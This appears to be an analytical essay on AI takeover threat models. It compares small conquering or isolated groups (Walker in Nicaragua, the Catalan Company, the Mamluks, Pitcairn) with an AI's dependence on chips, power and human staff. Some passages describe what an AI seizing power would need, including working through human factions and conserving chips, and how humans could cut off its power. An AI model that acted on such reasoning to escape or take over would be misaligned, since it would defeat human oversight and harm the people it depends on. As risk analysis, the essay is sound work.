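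Norse Greenland lost contact with Norway gradually. Starting in 1349, plague killed perhaps half of Norway's people. The royal ship that served Greenland was lost in the late 1360s, and the last bishop to live there died in 1378. Archaeologists have found knives sharpened almost to nothing, and bone and antler tools that other Norse people would have made of iron. The smaller, northern settlement was empty by about 1400. The last written record of Norse life in Greenland concerns a wedding in 1408, and the couple later lived in Iceland. The larger settlement ended around 1450.

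Historians have blamed the end of the Norse settlements in Greenland on colder weather, drought, rising seas, fighting with the Inuit and a fall in demand for walrus ivory. Chemical analysis of the settlers' bones shows that seafood went from roughly a fifth of their diet to as much as four fifths, which counts against an older explanation that they starved because they insisted on living like European farmers. There is little sign of mass death, and they seem to have taken most of their valuables with them. Plague had left farms vacant in Iceland and Norway, which emigrants could have taken over. If a few young adults left each year, those who stayed would have found it increasingly hard to marry and to crew the boats.

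The Norse Greenlanders could feed themselves, so lack of food alone probably did not end their colony. But they depended on trade for iron and timber, and probably on Iceland and Norway for some of their marriage partners. Shortages of all three took generations to become serious, which may be why historians still disagree about which one mattered most.

### Groups that survived separation

The first Greek settlers of Bactria, in what is now northern Afghanistan and neighbouring countries, were soldiers garrisoned there against their will. Alexander the Great conquered the region in 329–327 BC and, according to the ancient historian Arrian, left 13,500 soldiers there. When he died in 323, more than 20,000 settlers reportedly set out for home, but a Macedonian army stopped them and killed many. The Seleucid kings, who inherited this part of Alexander's empire, later sent more colonists.

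Around 250 BC Diodotus, the Seleucid governor of Bactria, broke away and made himself king. Within a few years the Parthians seized the region south-east of the Caspian Sea, on the main land route from Bactria to the rest of the Seleucid empire. The Greco-Bactrian kingdom still survived a Seleucid siege in 208–206 BC and then conquered part of India. It did not lose Bactria to nomads until between about 145 and 130 BC, and Greek kings ruled in parts of India for more than a century after that.

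By the time of the break, the Greeks had been in Bactria for nearly eighty years. Many had married local women, and they could raise and educate their own successors. They had irrigated farmland, and their subjects already made bricks, cloth and metal goods, so they could replace almost everything an army of the time needed. But Alexander's empire had won them the land and the workforce, so Bactria is an example of a group holding a conquest without a home society, rather than making one.

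Pitcairn had a much weaker start. In January 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty*, six Polynesian men, eleven or twelve Polynesian women and a baby girl landed on this uninhabited island of less than five square kilometres and burned the ship. The mutineers faced hanging if the navy found them, so nobody hoped for relief. Quarrels over women and land led to several murders, and by the end of 1800 only one of the fifteen men, John Adams, was alive. Yet when an American sealing ship called in 1808, he was living with several of the women and more than twenty children. In 1856 there were over 190 islanders.

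The women made this possible because they bore the children and knew how to grow and prepare yams and breadfruit and beat bark into cloth. The settlers could live without the *Bounty* and its muskets, which they could not have replaced.

Eighteen years was a short separation, though. Polynesians had earlier lived on Pitcairn for centuries and traded with Mangareva, about 500 kilometres away, but the trade stopped and they were gone before Europeans arrived. They too had families, land and technology suited to the island.

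### Henrich's model of skill loss

Even a group that feeds itself and raises children may slowly forget how to do difficult things. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, offered a mathematical explanation based on the case of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared after that.

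In the model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, and β measures how widely the results spread. A few do better than the teacher, by luck or experiment, and the more learners there are, the more skilled the best of them is likely to be.

Two quantities decide what happens to average skill. The best of N people stands above the average by about β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next generation, copying that person, falls short of him or her on average by α − 0.577β. (The 0.577 is a constant that comes from the lopsided bell curve Henrich uses for learners' results.) Subtracting the shortfall from the head start gives the change in average skill per generation:

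Change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The smallest number of learners that can maintain a skill is e^(α/β − 0.577), where α/β is higher for harder skills. The threshold is about 616 learners if α/β is 7 and about 1,674 if it is 8. Slightly harder skills therefore need far more people, while simple ones can keep improving even in a small group. This fits Tasmania, where some stone tools became finer as bone tools disappeared.

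Henrich took an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, left out children, and assumed that men and women learned different crafts. This gave about 1,000 learners for each skill, or 800 if older people are also left out. The same method would give roughly 400 to 750 for Norse Greenland, close to the threshold in the first example. But the Greenlanders had visitors for most of their history, and nobody knows α or β for their crafts.

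The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for what they did. He thought people were more likely to drop a skill because they had changed how they got food, or because it took too long to learn, than because they lacked experts to copy. He also objected that the model needed unrealistic values of α and β. Read and Andersson repeated in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) that it requires implausibly high levels of skill.

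Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, answered with an example. A grandmaster who scores 150 in an archery test trains 1,000 novices, most of whom then score between 20 and 40. Here α is 120 and β is 20, a ratio of 6, which does not seem absurd. By the formula, the best student should score about 180 on average, so the next grandmaster is better than the last. In a class of ten, the best student's expected score would be only about 88.

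Henrich also compared two island peoples off northern Australia who lived in equally warm climates. The Tiwi, who had little contact with the mainland, had much simpler food-getting tools than expected for their climate. The people of Groote Eylandt, who kept in contact, had tools about as complex as expected. The comparison supports Henrich's argument, but with only two cases, other differences between them could explain the result.

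Vaesen, Collard and colleagues made a broader attack in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They pointed out that the predicted link between population and skill disappears if children copy only their parents, or if everyone copies the most common way of doing things. They also argued that people can make up for a shortage of experts by practising more. They accepted only bone points as a definite loss in Tasmania. The points were easy to make, and the Tasmanians went on making harder things, including woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. They also counted eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortage, and only two of these found the predicted link.

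Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original paper had already allowed for copying parents. If even a small share of learners copy the best person instead, change is slower but the threshold stays the same. They cited evidence that foragers do learn from outstanding hunters, and laboratory experiments in which larger groups kept or improved skills better. They argued that the studies that found no link should have counted everyone with whom each group exchanged knowledge, not just the group's own members. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

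Not all experiments have supported Henrich. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distances improved over the generations only when people saw one predecessor's work, perhaps because the others had too much to remember.

Henrich and colleagues have a good answer on copying parents, and their point about connected populations is reasonable, though it makes the theory harder to test. Vaesen and colleagues are more convincing about Tasmania, at least in these exchanges. It is safest to assume that a small isolated group can lose skills, but that there is no reliable population size below which it must. Roanoke and Darien ended too soon for skill loss to matter. An AI's knowledge would not be affected in the same way, because an exact copy of a model's weights loses nothing,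 so α and β are both zero.

### Strength at landing and the ability to make things

The first Darien colony had about 1,200 people and fifty cannon, and it lasted seven months. Pitcairn started with fewer than thirty people and lost nearly all its men to violence and illness, but its population grew. Pitcairn also had no hostile neighbours and none of Darien's fevers, and with so few cases it is impossible to separate such advantages from what the settlers could do for themselves. Still, military strength at landing is a poor guide to which groups survived. A better one is whether they could feed themselves, raise children and replace the tools they relied on. The Greenland settlers fed themselves and raised children for centuries but were never fully able to replace their tools.

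The Pitcairn settlers were an independent lineage, meaning a population that reproduces itself and passes on its skills and loyalties without help from those it would conquer. The Greeks of Bactria came close, but they relied on the labour of people they had already conquered. The Bactrian Greeks were also the only group here that conquered anyone else after losing touch with home. Pitcairn's families survived by giving up ships and guns for gardens and bark cloth, which would have been useless for conquest. An AI could not survive by retreating to a simpler way of living, because it needs advanced chips to run.

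## Adventurers and soldiers who took states without backing from home

Several groups of soldiers have seized a state without backing from a home government. They are harder to reconcile with the objection than the Pitcairn islanders, who never tried to conquer anyone, or the Greeks of Bactria, who held land that Alexander's empire had won for them. Usually someone in the state had hired the soldiers or invited them in, and they then lived on its taxes, land and labour.

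### William Walker in Nicaragua

In the 1850s, a private adventurer who invaded a foreign country without his government's authority was called a filibuster. William Walker, a newspaper editor from Tennessee, was the most successful of them, though his first expedition failed. In 1853, according to American Heritage, he landed in Lower California, in Mexico, with forty-odd followers and proclaimed a republic with himself as president. In May 1854, he and the last of his men walked back to the border and surrendered to a US officer.

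Walker went to Nicaragua by invitation. The country was in a civil war between the Democrats, based in the city of León, and the more conservative Legitimists, based in Granada. Late in 1854 the Democrats' leader, Francisco Castellón, offered to hire 300 American soldiers. Walker recalls in *The war in Nicaragua* (1860) that he refused this contract because it broke the US Neutrality Act, which barred recruiting on American soil for foreign armies. He asked for one that described the men as colonists. Castellón's second contract did so, and guaranteed them the right to bear arms for ever.

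Walker wrote his memoir while he hoped to return to Nicaragua, so he had reason to flatter himself and his cause. But he is frank about how little he started with. The largest gift he mentions is $1,000. The sheriff of San Francisco seized his ship, an old brig, over its owner's debts. One night in May 1855, the 58 passengers kept the sheriff's guard busy in the cabin while a tug towed the ship out to sea.

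Their first attack in Nicaragua failed. In October, with Nicaraguan allies, they boarded a steamer on Lake Nicaragua, landed near Granada, the Legitimist capital, and took it by surprise. The two parties then agreed to share a government under a moderate president, Patricio Rivas, with Walker as commander-in-chief and the Legitimists' general, Ponciano Corral, as minister of war. Within days Walker intercepted letters in which Corral asked for help from abroad. A court martial made up of Americans tried Corral, and Walker had him shot. The new government was recognised less than five months after Walker landed.

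The steamer belonged to the Accessory Transit Company, an American firm that carried travellers between the east and west coasts of the United States. There was no railway across the continent yet, so its passengers crossed Nicaragua by river boat, lake steamer and a short road. Recruits could come the same way, and Cornelius Garrison, the company's agent in San Francisco, paid the fares of many of the early ones. By March 1856 there were over 1,200 Americans in Nicaragua who could bear arms. The government offered 250 acres to every adult settler. The University of Pittsburgh's summary of Michel Gobat's history *Empire by Invitation* puts the total number of colonists at about 12,000.

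Walker understood how valuable the company was to him. "The control of the Transit is, to Americans, the control of Nicaragua," he wrote. But he made an enemy of Cornelius Vanderbilt, the shipping magnate who had just regained control of the company. Garrison and a New York partner, Charles Morgan, wanted the route for themselves. In February 1856 Walker helped draft a decree that cancelled the company's charter, on the grounds that it had built no canal and had not paid what it owed the state. A second decree gave the route to Garrison and Morgan's side. President Rivas signed the first gladly but called the second "a sale of the country". Walker held back the news long enough for more than 250 further recruits to leave New Orleans at Vanderbilt's expense.

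Walker soon began losing his Nicaraguan support as well. Rivas broke with him in June, and Walker became president himself after an election that his own side ran. He confiscated his opponents' estates and made slavery legal again, partly to attract help from the American South. Costa Rica had already declared war, and by the autumn Guatemala, El Salvador and Honduras also had troops in the country. Del Buono (2017), in *The Business of Empire*, adds that Britain supplied the coalition because it believed Walker was an agent of the United States.

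Disease killed Walker's men at least as fast as the enemy did. Of 419 people besieged in Granada late in 1856, 120 died of cholera and typhus in about three weeks, and another 110 were killed or wounded. His army could survive such losses only if ships kept arriving.

The coalition was also in trouble. In *La venganza de Vanderbilt*, a translated chapter of his history of the filibusters, William Scroggs judges that by mid-December Walker's prospects were better than at any time since the coalition war began. The allied armies had lost more men than he had and were close to breaking up. But two Vanderbilt agents had reached Costa Rica in late November with a plan to seize the steamers. One of them, Sylvanus Spencer, had been an engineer on the boats and knew the river and the crews.

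Just before Christmas, Spencer and 120 Costa Ricans came down the San Juan river on rafts and surprised Walker's guard post at dinner. They took four river steamers at the Caribbean port before dawn, and most of the captains and crews agreed to work for them. Spencer then gave the usual all-clear signal to the fort where the river leaves the lake, captured its commander when he came aboard, and forced him to sign a surrender order. The last and largest steamer arrived early in January, full of ordinary travellers from California. Its captain wanted to run past the fort's guns to safety, but Morgan's son-in-law was on board and forbade it. A Costa Rican army of 800 followed Spencer, with rifles and ammunition that Vanderbilt had supplied.

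A recruit who landed that month recalled in Latin American Studies' *The Walker Expedition* that Walker woke one morning to find himself cut off from the United States, "his base of supplies". By Walker's figures, about 550 men reached the river's mouth between January and March. Hardly any of them reached Walker. Their officers quarrelled, British naval captains offered passage to anyone who claimed to be a British subject, and two attempts to retake the main fort on the river failed.

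Walker surrendered on 1 May 1857 to Charles Davis, a US Navy captain who had refused to let Walker's only warship leave port. Walker had arrived as the ally of one side in a civil war, but by the time he surrendered, only 40 of the roughly 460 people in his garrison, excluding prisoners, were Nicaraguan soldiers.

*William Walker (American National Biography)*, an extract from House Divided, says that cutting Walker's supply routes made him easy to defeat. Walker was too optimistic in thinking that the effort his American supporters made would have secured his position if it had come three months earlier. His general Charles Henningsen counted 2,518 men who served during the war, of whom about 1,000 died and 700 deserted. Even with the river open, Walker would have had to replace most of his army every year or two while fighting four neighbouring states and most Nicaraguans. Vanderbilt's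 plan probably hastened his defeat, though in December the coalition might have collapsed first.

Walker shows how far a conqueror can get without his government's support. He is weaker evidence about conquest without a home society, because nearly all his soldiers, money and guns came from private Americans. He tried again in 1860, and a firing squad in Honduras shot him.

### The Catalan Company

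The Catalan Company, an army of mercenaries mostly from Catalonia and Aragon, got much less from home. It had fought in Sicily for King Frederick II until a peace treaty in 1302 left it without work. Its leader, Roger de Flor, then offered its services to the Byzantine emperor Andronikos II, who was losing Anatolia to the Turks. The Company reached Constantinople in 1303 with about 1,500 horsemen, 4,000 infantry and 1,000 seamen, according to *Catalan domination in Greece during the 14th century* (Ayensa i Prat, 2020). These figures come from Ramon Muntaner, the Company's administrator, who may have exaggerated them slightly.

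The Catalans beat the Turks but robbed the Greeks they had come to protect. In April 1305 a rival band of mercenaries murdered Roger in the palace of the emperor's son, who seems to have known about the plot. The Company declared war on the empire and lived by plunder for the next five years, first in Thrace and then in Macedonia, moving on when there was nothing left to take. It was dangerous in open country but could not capture Thessalonica, because it had no equipment to break down the walls.

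In 1310 Walter of Brienne, the French duke of Athens, hired the Company to extend his lands northwards. He dismissed most of the men after two months and refused to pay them what he had agreed. On 15 March 1311 the Company destroyed his army at Halmyros, in Thessaly, and killed him and nearly all his nobles. Military Wiki's *Battle of Halmyros* gives the Company 4,000 infantry and 2,000 cavalry, including 1,100 Turkish cavalry. If those figures are right, more than half its cavalry were Turks, whom the Company had originally sailed east to fight.

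The battle removed the duchy's ruling class but left almost everything else in place. The Catalans occupied the main castles with hardly any resistance, shared out the towns, and married the dead men's widows. Muntaner remarks that some of these ladies were so distinguished that their new husbands were not fit to bring them water to wash their hands. According to William Miller's *A History of Frankish Greece (1204-1566)*, the Catalans also gained the duke's estates, a land tax, and houses in Thebes whose tenants paid rent in wax. Most Greeks had no civic rights under the Catalans, and the French had also treated them as inferior.

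The Catalans lacked a duke whom other rulers would recognise. They offered the position to one of their prisoners, who refused, and then to another, who accepted. But Venice, the Byzantine emperor, the French rulers of southern Greece and Walter's widow were all hostile, and in 1312 the Company asked Frederick of Sicily for one of his sons. He named Manfred, who was five, and sent a governor with five galleys. In Miller's view this arrangement suited both sides. The Catalans largely ran their own affairs, while Sicilian diplomats made excuses to Venice and the pope for Catalan piracy. The Catalans acquired a kind of home society only after they had won, and mainly for the legal title it gave them.

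The Catalan Company ruled Athens for more than seventy years. Mercenaries from Navarre took Thebes from it in 1379, and Nerio Acciaioli, a lord from a Florentine banking family, took Athens in 1388.

The Company's victory is a clear exception to the objection's first premise. Its men had learned to fight in Spain and Sicily, but by 1311 they had lived for years on what they could take. They could do this because their enemies used the same kinds of horses, armour and food, whereas Cortés could not take gunpowder from the Aztecs, who had none. The strong form of the objection therefore fails as a general rule about conquerors, though it could still be true of AI, whose equipment is much harder to obtain during a conquest.

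### The Mamluks of Egypt

The Mamluks were already the best part of the army when they took power in Egypt. They were slave soldiers (*mamluk* is Arabic for "owned"), at this time usually Turks from the grasslands north of the Black Sea. The sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of them in the 1240s, because Mongol conquests had made such captives plentiful and he trusted them more than he trusted his relatives or his free troops.

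Sultan al-Salih Ayyub of Egypt died in November 1249, during an invasion by Louis IX of France. His Mamluks, soldiers who had been bought as slaves, played a leading part in defeating the French, but his son Turanshah, the new sultan, began giving important posts to his own followers. The Mamluks killed him in May 1250, and within months one of their officers, Aybak, was sultan. The Mamluks took over a working treasury and a system that gave each officer the taxes from particular villages, so Egyptian farmers paid for the new regime from the start. In 1261 the Mamluk sultan Baybars installed a refugee from the family of the caliphs of Baghdad as caliph in Cairo. The caliph had almost no power, but he could formally appoint Baybars, a former slave, as sultan.

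The Mamluks largely kept their sons out of the corps, so each generation had to buy recruits to replace itself. Merchants bought boys on the steppe, and later mostly in the Caucasus, and brought them to Egypt by sea or overland. The sultan and his senior officers bought them and put them in barracks, where they studied Islam and then trained for years with horse, lance and bow. When they finished, their master freed them and gave them a horse, weapons and pay. They were supposed to stay loyal to him and to the men they had trained with, who took the place of a family.

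A Mamluk's son was born free and grew up in Egypt with property to inherit. He could join a less prestigious part of the army, or become a scholar or official. Some sultans, however, gave high commands to Mamluks' sons. Descendants of the sultan Qalawun also held the throne for most of the century after 1279, although powerful officers often ruled in their names.

This way of recruiting depended on foreigners at every stage. The Mongol khans of the Golden Horde ruled the steppe, Genoese merchants carried many of the slaves, and the Byzantine emperor controlled the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. Baybars courted both the khan and the emperor, and a treaty of 1281 expressly allowed slave merchants through the straits. Popes forbade Christians to sell Egypt slaves or weapons, but some Italians kept doing so because it paid well. Because the Mamluks had several suppliers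 and more than one route, they were much harder to cut off than Walker.

Plague, which arrived in 1347 and kept coming back, did more damage than any embargo. In later outbreaks, newly imported recruits died in especially large numbers. Plague also killed taxpayers, so the sultans had less money when they needed more replacements. Fifteenth-century sultans often bought older recruits and trained them for less time, and these men rioted when their pay was late. Changes of ruler were also dangerous, because each new sultan promoted the Mamluks he had bought and pushed aside his predecessor's.

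After the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453, they could stop ships carrying slave recruits from the Black Sea to Egypt, but they ended the Mamluk sultanate by force. Sultan Selim I, whose army had far more guns, beat the Mamluks in Syria in 1516 and outside Cairo in January 1517. Purchases of slave recruits continued after the conquest, and by the eighteenth century Mamluk households again dominated Egypt under nominal Ottoman rule.

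The Mamluks governed Egypt for 267 years by bringing in recruits from abroad, so a ruling group evidently does not need its children to succeed it if it can obtain and train replacements. Because the recruits were foreign, Egyptians paid for the next generation of soldiers but could not cut off the supply. An AI would be in a weaker position, because the people it would have to conquer make its chips and could refuse to supply them.

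### Sarawak and Equatorial Guinea

James Brooke, a former officer in the East India Company's army, took power with even fewer men than Walker. He bought an armed schooner with his inheritance and reached Sarawak, in northern Borneo, in 1839. The district was in revolt against the sultan of Brunei, whose representative promised to make Brooke governor if he helped end the revolt. Brooke did so, and became governor in 1841. He ruled through Malay chiefs and relied heavily on local fighters. When Chinese gold miners attacked his capital in 1857, he escaped, and his nephew brought local forces to help drive them out.

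The British government did not send Brooke to Sarawak, but the Royal Navy attacked his enemies several times in the 1840s, treating them as pirates. It is unclear how long he would have lasted without the navy's help. His family ruled Sarawak until the Japanese invaded in 1941.

A plot to seize oil-rich Equatorial Guinea in 2004 failed before any fighting began. Simon Mann, a former British officer, planned to replace President Teodoro Obiang with an exiled opponent, Severo Moto. Most of his men flew from South Africa to Harare to collect weapons they had ordered there. In March the Zimbabwean authorities arrested Mann and some seventy others and seized their aircraft. Police in Equatorial Guinea arrested an advance party. South African officials had learned of the plan beforehand. The plotters had money, experience and a candidate for president, but their plan depended on going unnoticed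 by the governments of South Africa and Zimbabwe.

### What a captured state could not supply

A small group could take over a state because it had to replace only the people at the top. Farmers had to plant no matter who ruled, and tax collectors already knew what each village owed. The conquistadors also used existing native tribute and labour, through the encomienda, but only after they had fought their way in. Most of the adventurers and slave soldiers started closer to power because a ruler or faction wanted their help.

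The adventurers could get food and money from a captured state more easily than soldiers they could trust. Walker needed foreign soldiers because few Nicaraguans would fight for him, and most of the foreigners had to come by steamer, on a route an enemy could cut by closing the San Juan river. Brooke had kept local allies, so he needed very few foreigners and did not depend on such a route.

These histories are a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed. Rulers hired mercenaries for centuries and mostly kept their thrones. Other filibusters did much worse than Walker. The Spanish authorities in Cuba executed Narciso López in 1851 after his last invasion. Henry Crabb led a party into the Mexican state of Sonora in 1857, and Mexican forces killed him and nearly all his men.

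An AI that a company or a government has put to work is already inside the society it might try to take over, as the Mamluks were, and it might work through a human faction, as Walker did at first. But it would have more trouble than a soldier living on what it captured, because a soldier can take bread from a farmer who hates him, while a data centre needs skilled people who turn up and do their jobs properly. Those people could change sides as easily as the steamer crews on the San Juan did.

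## What AI systems need from people to keep running

An AI that lost the cooperation of its data centre's staff would soon have trouble running. It also depends, less urgently, on people further up the supply chain, such as quartz miners in North Carolina and mirror makers in Germany. In a January 2026 blog post, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, along with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. No such population exists today, because people do some of the work at every step from mining materials to supplying power.

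### From quartz to wafers

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. To make wafers, a manufacturer melts silicon in a quartz crucible at more than 1,400°C, dips in a seed crystal and slowly pulls out a solid cylinder, which machines then slice. The quartz has to be extremely pure because impurities would leak into the silicon. Each crucible can be used only once. The American Ceramic Society estimates that Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, supplies 70 to 90 per cent of the quartz for these crucibles.

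Two companies produce it there, according to Goodin's 2026 summary for the US Geological Survey, *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*. They crush, wash and sort the rock, then treat it with chemicals and heat. People operate and repair the heavy machinery. Hurricane Helene damaged the area's roads and power supply in 2024, according to TechInsights' *Hurricane Helene Disrupts Access to the World's most Critical Quartz Mine*. The mines reopened within weeks.

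Spruce Pine dominates the market partly because of price. In 2025 China announced quartz reserves of over 35 million tonnes, which early tests found to be slightly less pure than Spruce Pine's. Manufacturers could also use quartz crystal grown in a factory, but Goodin notes that they rarely do because it is expensive. An AI with no other source might accept the expense, but someone would still have to build the factories.

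### Lithography machines and chip factories

A chip factory builds circuits on a wafer in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. It has more than 44,000 staff and 5,100 suppliers, including the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, which develops the optics with it. About 95 per cent of the lithography systems that ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Most of those are older and simpler than the extreme ultraviolet machines, and customers rely on ASML's parts and engineers to keep them running. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* mentions that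 the engineers now use AI to help diagnose faults. The engineers still do the repairs.

Most advanced AI processors come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company with factories mainly in Taiwan. It buys its wafers from five suppliers. TSMC reported 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, including 44,690 professionals and 24,917 technicians. An automated transport system carries wafers between machines, software routes them, and AI helps look for defects. Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help* reports that TSMC says it no longer needs many engineers at the plants.

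TSMC's workforce grew by 8 per cent in 2025 despite automation. The number of technicians rose by only 2 per cent while the number of professionals rose by 10 per cent, so the company seems to have found it easier to save on routine work than on engineering. The work that still needs people includes maintaining expensive machines and diagnosing and fixing their faults to reduce downtime, according to a TSMC job advertisement for equipment engineers.

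An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Other specialised plants join the memory and processor on a single base. This step is called packaging, and IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* describes it as a bottleneck for AI chips. Staff in this part of the supply chain can act together, and the same article mentions labour tensions at Micron's plants in Taiwan. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then assemble the servers, still with a good deal of manual work.

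### Data centres and electricity

Large AI data centres draw tens to hundreds of megawatts each, and their demand can rise or fall quickly enough to strain the local grid, as *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) explains. Nearly all that electricity ends up as heat. One cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses 120 to 140 kilowatts, according to *GPU Density Benchmarks 2026* by the cooling company Nautilus Data Technologies. That is about as much as sixty electric kettles, in a space the size of a wardrobe. Air cannot carry the heat away fast enough, so pumps push liquid past the chips.

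Electricians, pipefitters and other skilled workers build data centres. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts the shortage of such workers as a fourth limit on American AI construction, after chips, money and power. A finished data centre needs far fewer people. Software controls the cooling and moves work away from broken servers, while technicians replace failed parts, mend leaks and test the generators.

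Electricity comes from thousands of power plants with many different owners, so no supplier has a position like ASML's. Automatic controls balance supply and demand from second to second, but operators monitor them from control rooms, and crews regularly service the plants and repair power lines after storms. A utility can also cut off an individual data centre, which matters more to the AI running there than the number of utilities elsewhere.

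### How soon each loss would matter

An AI could go longest without the industry that is slowest to rebuild. The times below are rough because sites keep very different reserves.

| What stops | When AI systems start to fail | What delays it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Minutes | Spare pumps; chips that slow down or shut off before they burn |
| Electricity from the grid | Minutes to days | Batteries, then diesel generators |
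| Fuel deliveries and grid repair | Days to months | Fuel stocks; wind, solar and hydroelectric power |
| Replacement of failed chips | Years | Spare chips, good cooling, parts from dead servers |
| Construction of new chip factories | A decade or more | The chips and factories that already exist |

If grid power fails, batteries usually power a data centre for a few minutes while its generators start, and the generators often have a day or two of diesel on site. After that, trucks have to bring more. Many gas-fired power plants keep little or no fuel and depend on a pipeline, whereas a coal plant may have enough for weeks. A nuclear reactor can go well over a year between refuellings, but it needs operators throughout. Solar panels and wind turbines need no fuel, so a data centre with its own panels and enough batteries might run until an essential part broke. A failed high-voltage transformer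 could shut a site down for good, because manufacturers often take years to deliver a new one.

People who wanted to switch off an AI could therefore do so very quickly if they knew where it was running and controlled the building or its power supply. Waiting for its chips to wear out would not help them. An AI needs electricity constantly, as the settlers at Darien needed food, but it can go longer without new chips, as the Norse Greenlanders could without iron.

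### How long the existing chips would last

Most published failure rates for AI chips come from training runs, in which thousands of chips work on one job and a single fault can interrupt all of them. The most widely quoted rate is based on Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI. Meta's figures, reproduced in Lockwood's online notes on computer reliability, show 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these and faults in their memory caused 72. Those 220 faults amount to 1.3 per cent of the chips in 54 days, or about 9 per cent a year, the rate Tom's Hardware published.

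Suppose that 9 per cent of the surviving chips fail each year and nobody replaces them. The share still working after *n* years is

(1 − 0.09)^n

which gives about 62 per cent after five years and 39 per cent after ten, if the power stays on. An AI population that began with a million chips would still have 390,000 of them a decade later.

The real losses would probably be smaller, because this calculation treats every interruption as a dead chip. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting would have resolved 73 per cent.

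Newer figures are also lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server has eight GPUs, and every fault in a GPU or its memory again counts as a dead chip, about 3 per cent of the chips die each year. At that rate, 86 per cent would still work after five years and 74 per cent after ten.

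Older chips have lasted well too. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes 128 second-hand GPUs that ran for a year with only one replacement. The American supercomputer Titan ran for nearly seven years, and *SSH-Net* (2026) counts a first serious fault in about 22 per cent of the 19,319 Titan GPUs in its cleaned data. GPUs at the top of each cabinet failed sooner. The software engineer Sean Goedecke explains in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that cold air entered at the bottom, where more than 95 per cent lasted three years. An AI that could not get new chips would have good reason to keep its existing ones cool and run them gently.

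Goedecke also examines the claim that AI chips last three years at most. The claim comes from an anonymous Google architect, in what looks like a paid interview. It fits badly with a Fortune (2025) report that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old AI chips at full use. Companies often retire chips early because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but that reason would matter less to an AI with no new chips to buy.

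Other parts may fail before the GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in IBM's AI systems, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. In the second-hand cluster, seven of the eight devices that failed were ordinary processors or network cards. Even if all its GPUs work, a server with a dead network card is useless until someone replaces the card. Dead servers could supply spare parts for years, but only if people or capable robots were there to move the parts. Failure rates may also rise as equipment ages, which a fixed annual percentage does not account for.

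The chips already in place could probably keep an AI running for five years or more, even with no chip industry. During that time, the AI would need people mostly to supply electricity and make repairs.

To last much longer or to grow, an AI system would need chip factories. In May 2026, TSMC had 18 new chip and packaging plants under construction or recently begun (Brown 2026, *TSMC Symposium*). Its first factory in Arizona entered mass production in 2024, more than four years after the company announced it, even though TSMC had experienced staff and a full set of suppliers. Anyone starting without them would need far longer, and how much longer depends largely on what their staff know.

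### An industry with machines and textbooks but no staff

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that experienced workers have it but have not written it down. The Aztecs had the same difficulty on a smaller scale when they captured a Spanish cannon but no one who could operate it.

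TSMC does write a great deal down. Its staff registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and an AI with access to that register would have a large head start on Lee's survivors. But the company plans its training on the principle that 70 per cent of learning comes from experience, 20 per cent from feedback and guidance, and 10 per cent from courses. This split is a common rule of thumb in corporate training rather than a measurement, though it fits Lee's description of the work. AI Impacts adds that other organisations have found such local expertise hard to copy.

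Cotra gives two reasons why AI systems might manage better than Lee's survivors. Companies may already have trained them to do the Taiwanese workers' jobs, because automating those jobs would be profitable. Systems with enough general intelligence could also work out the missing knowledge by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and experimenting efficiently.

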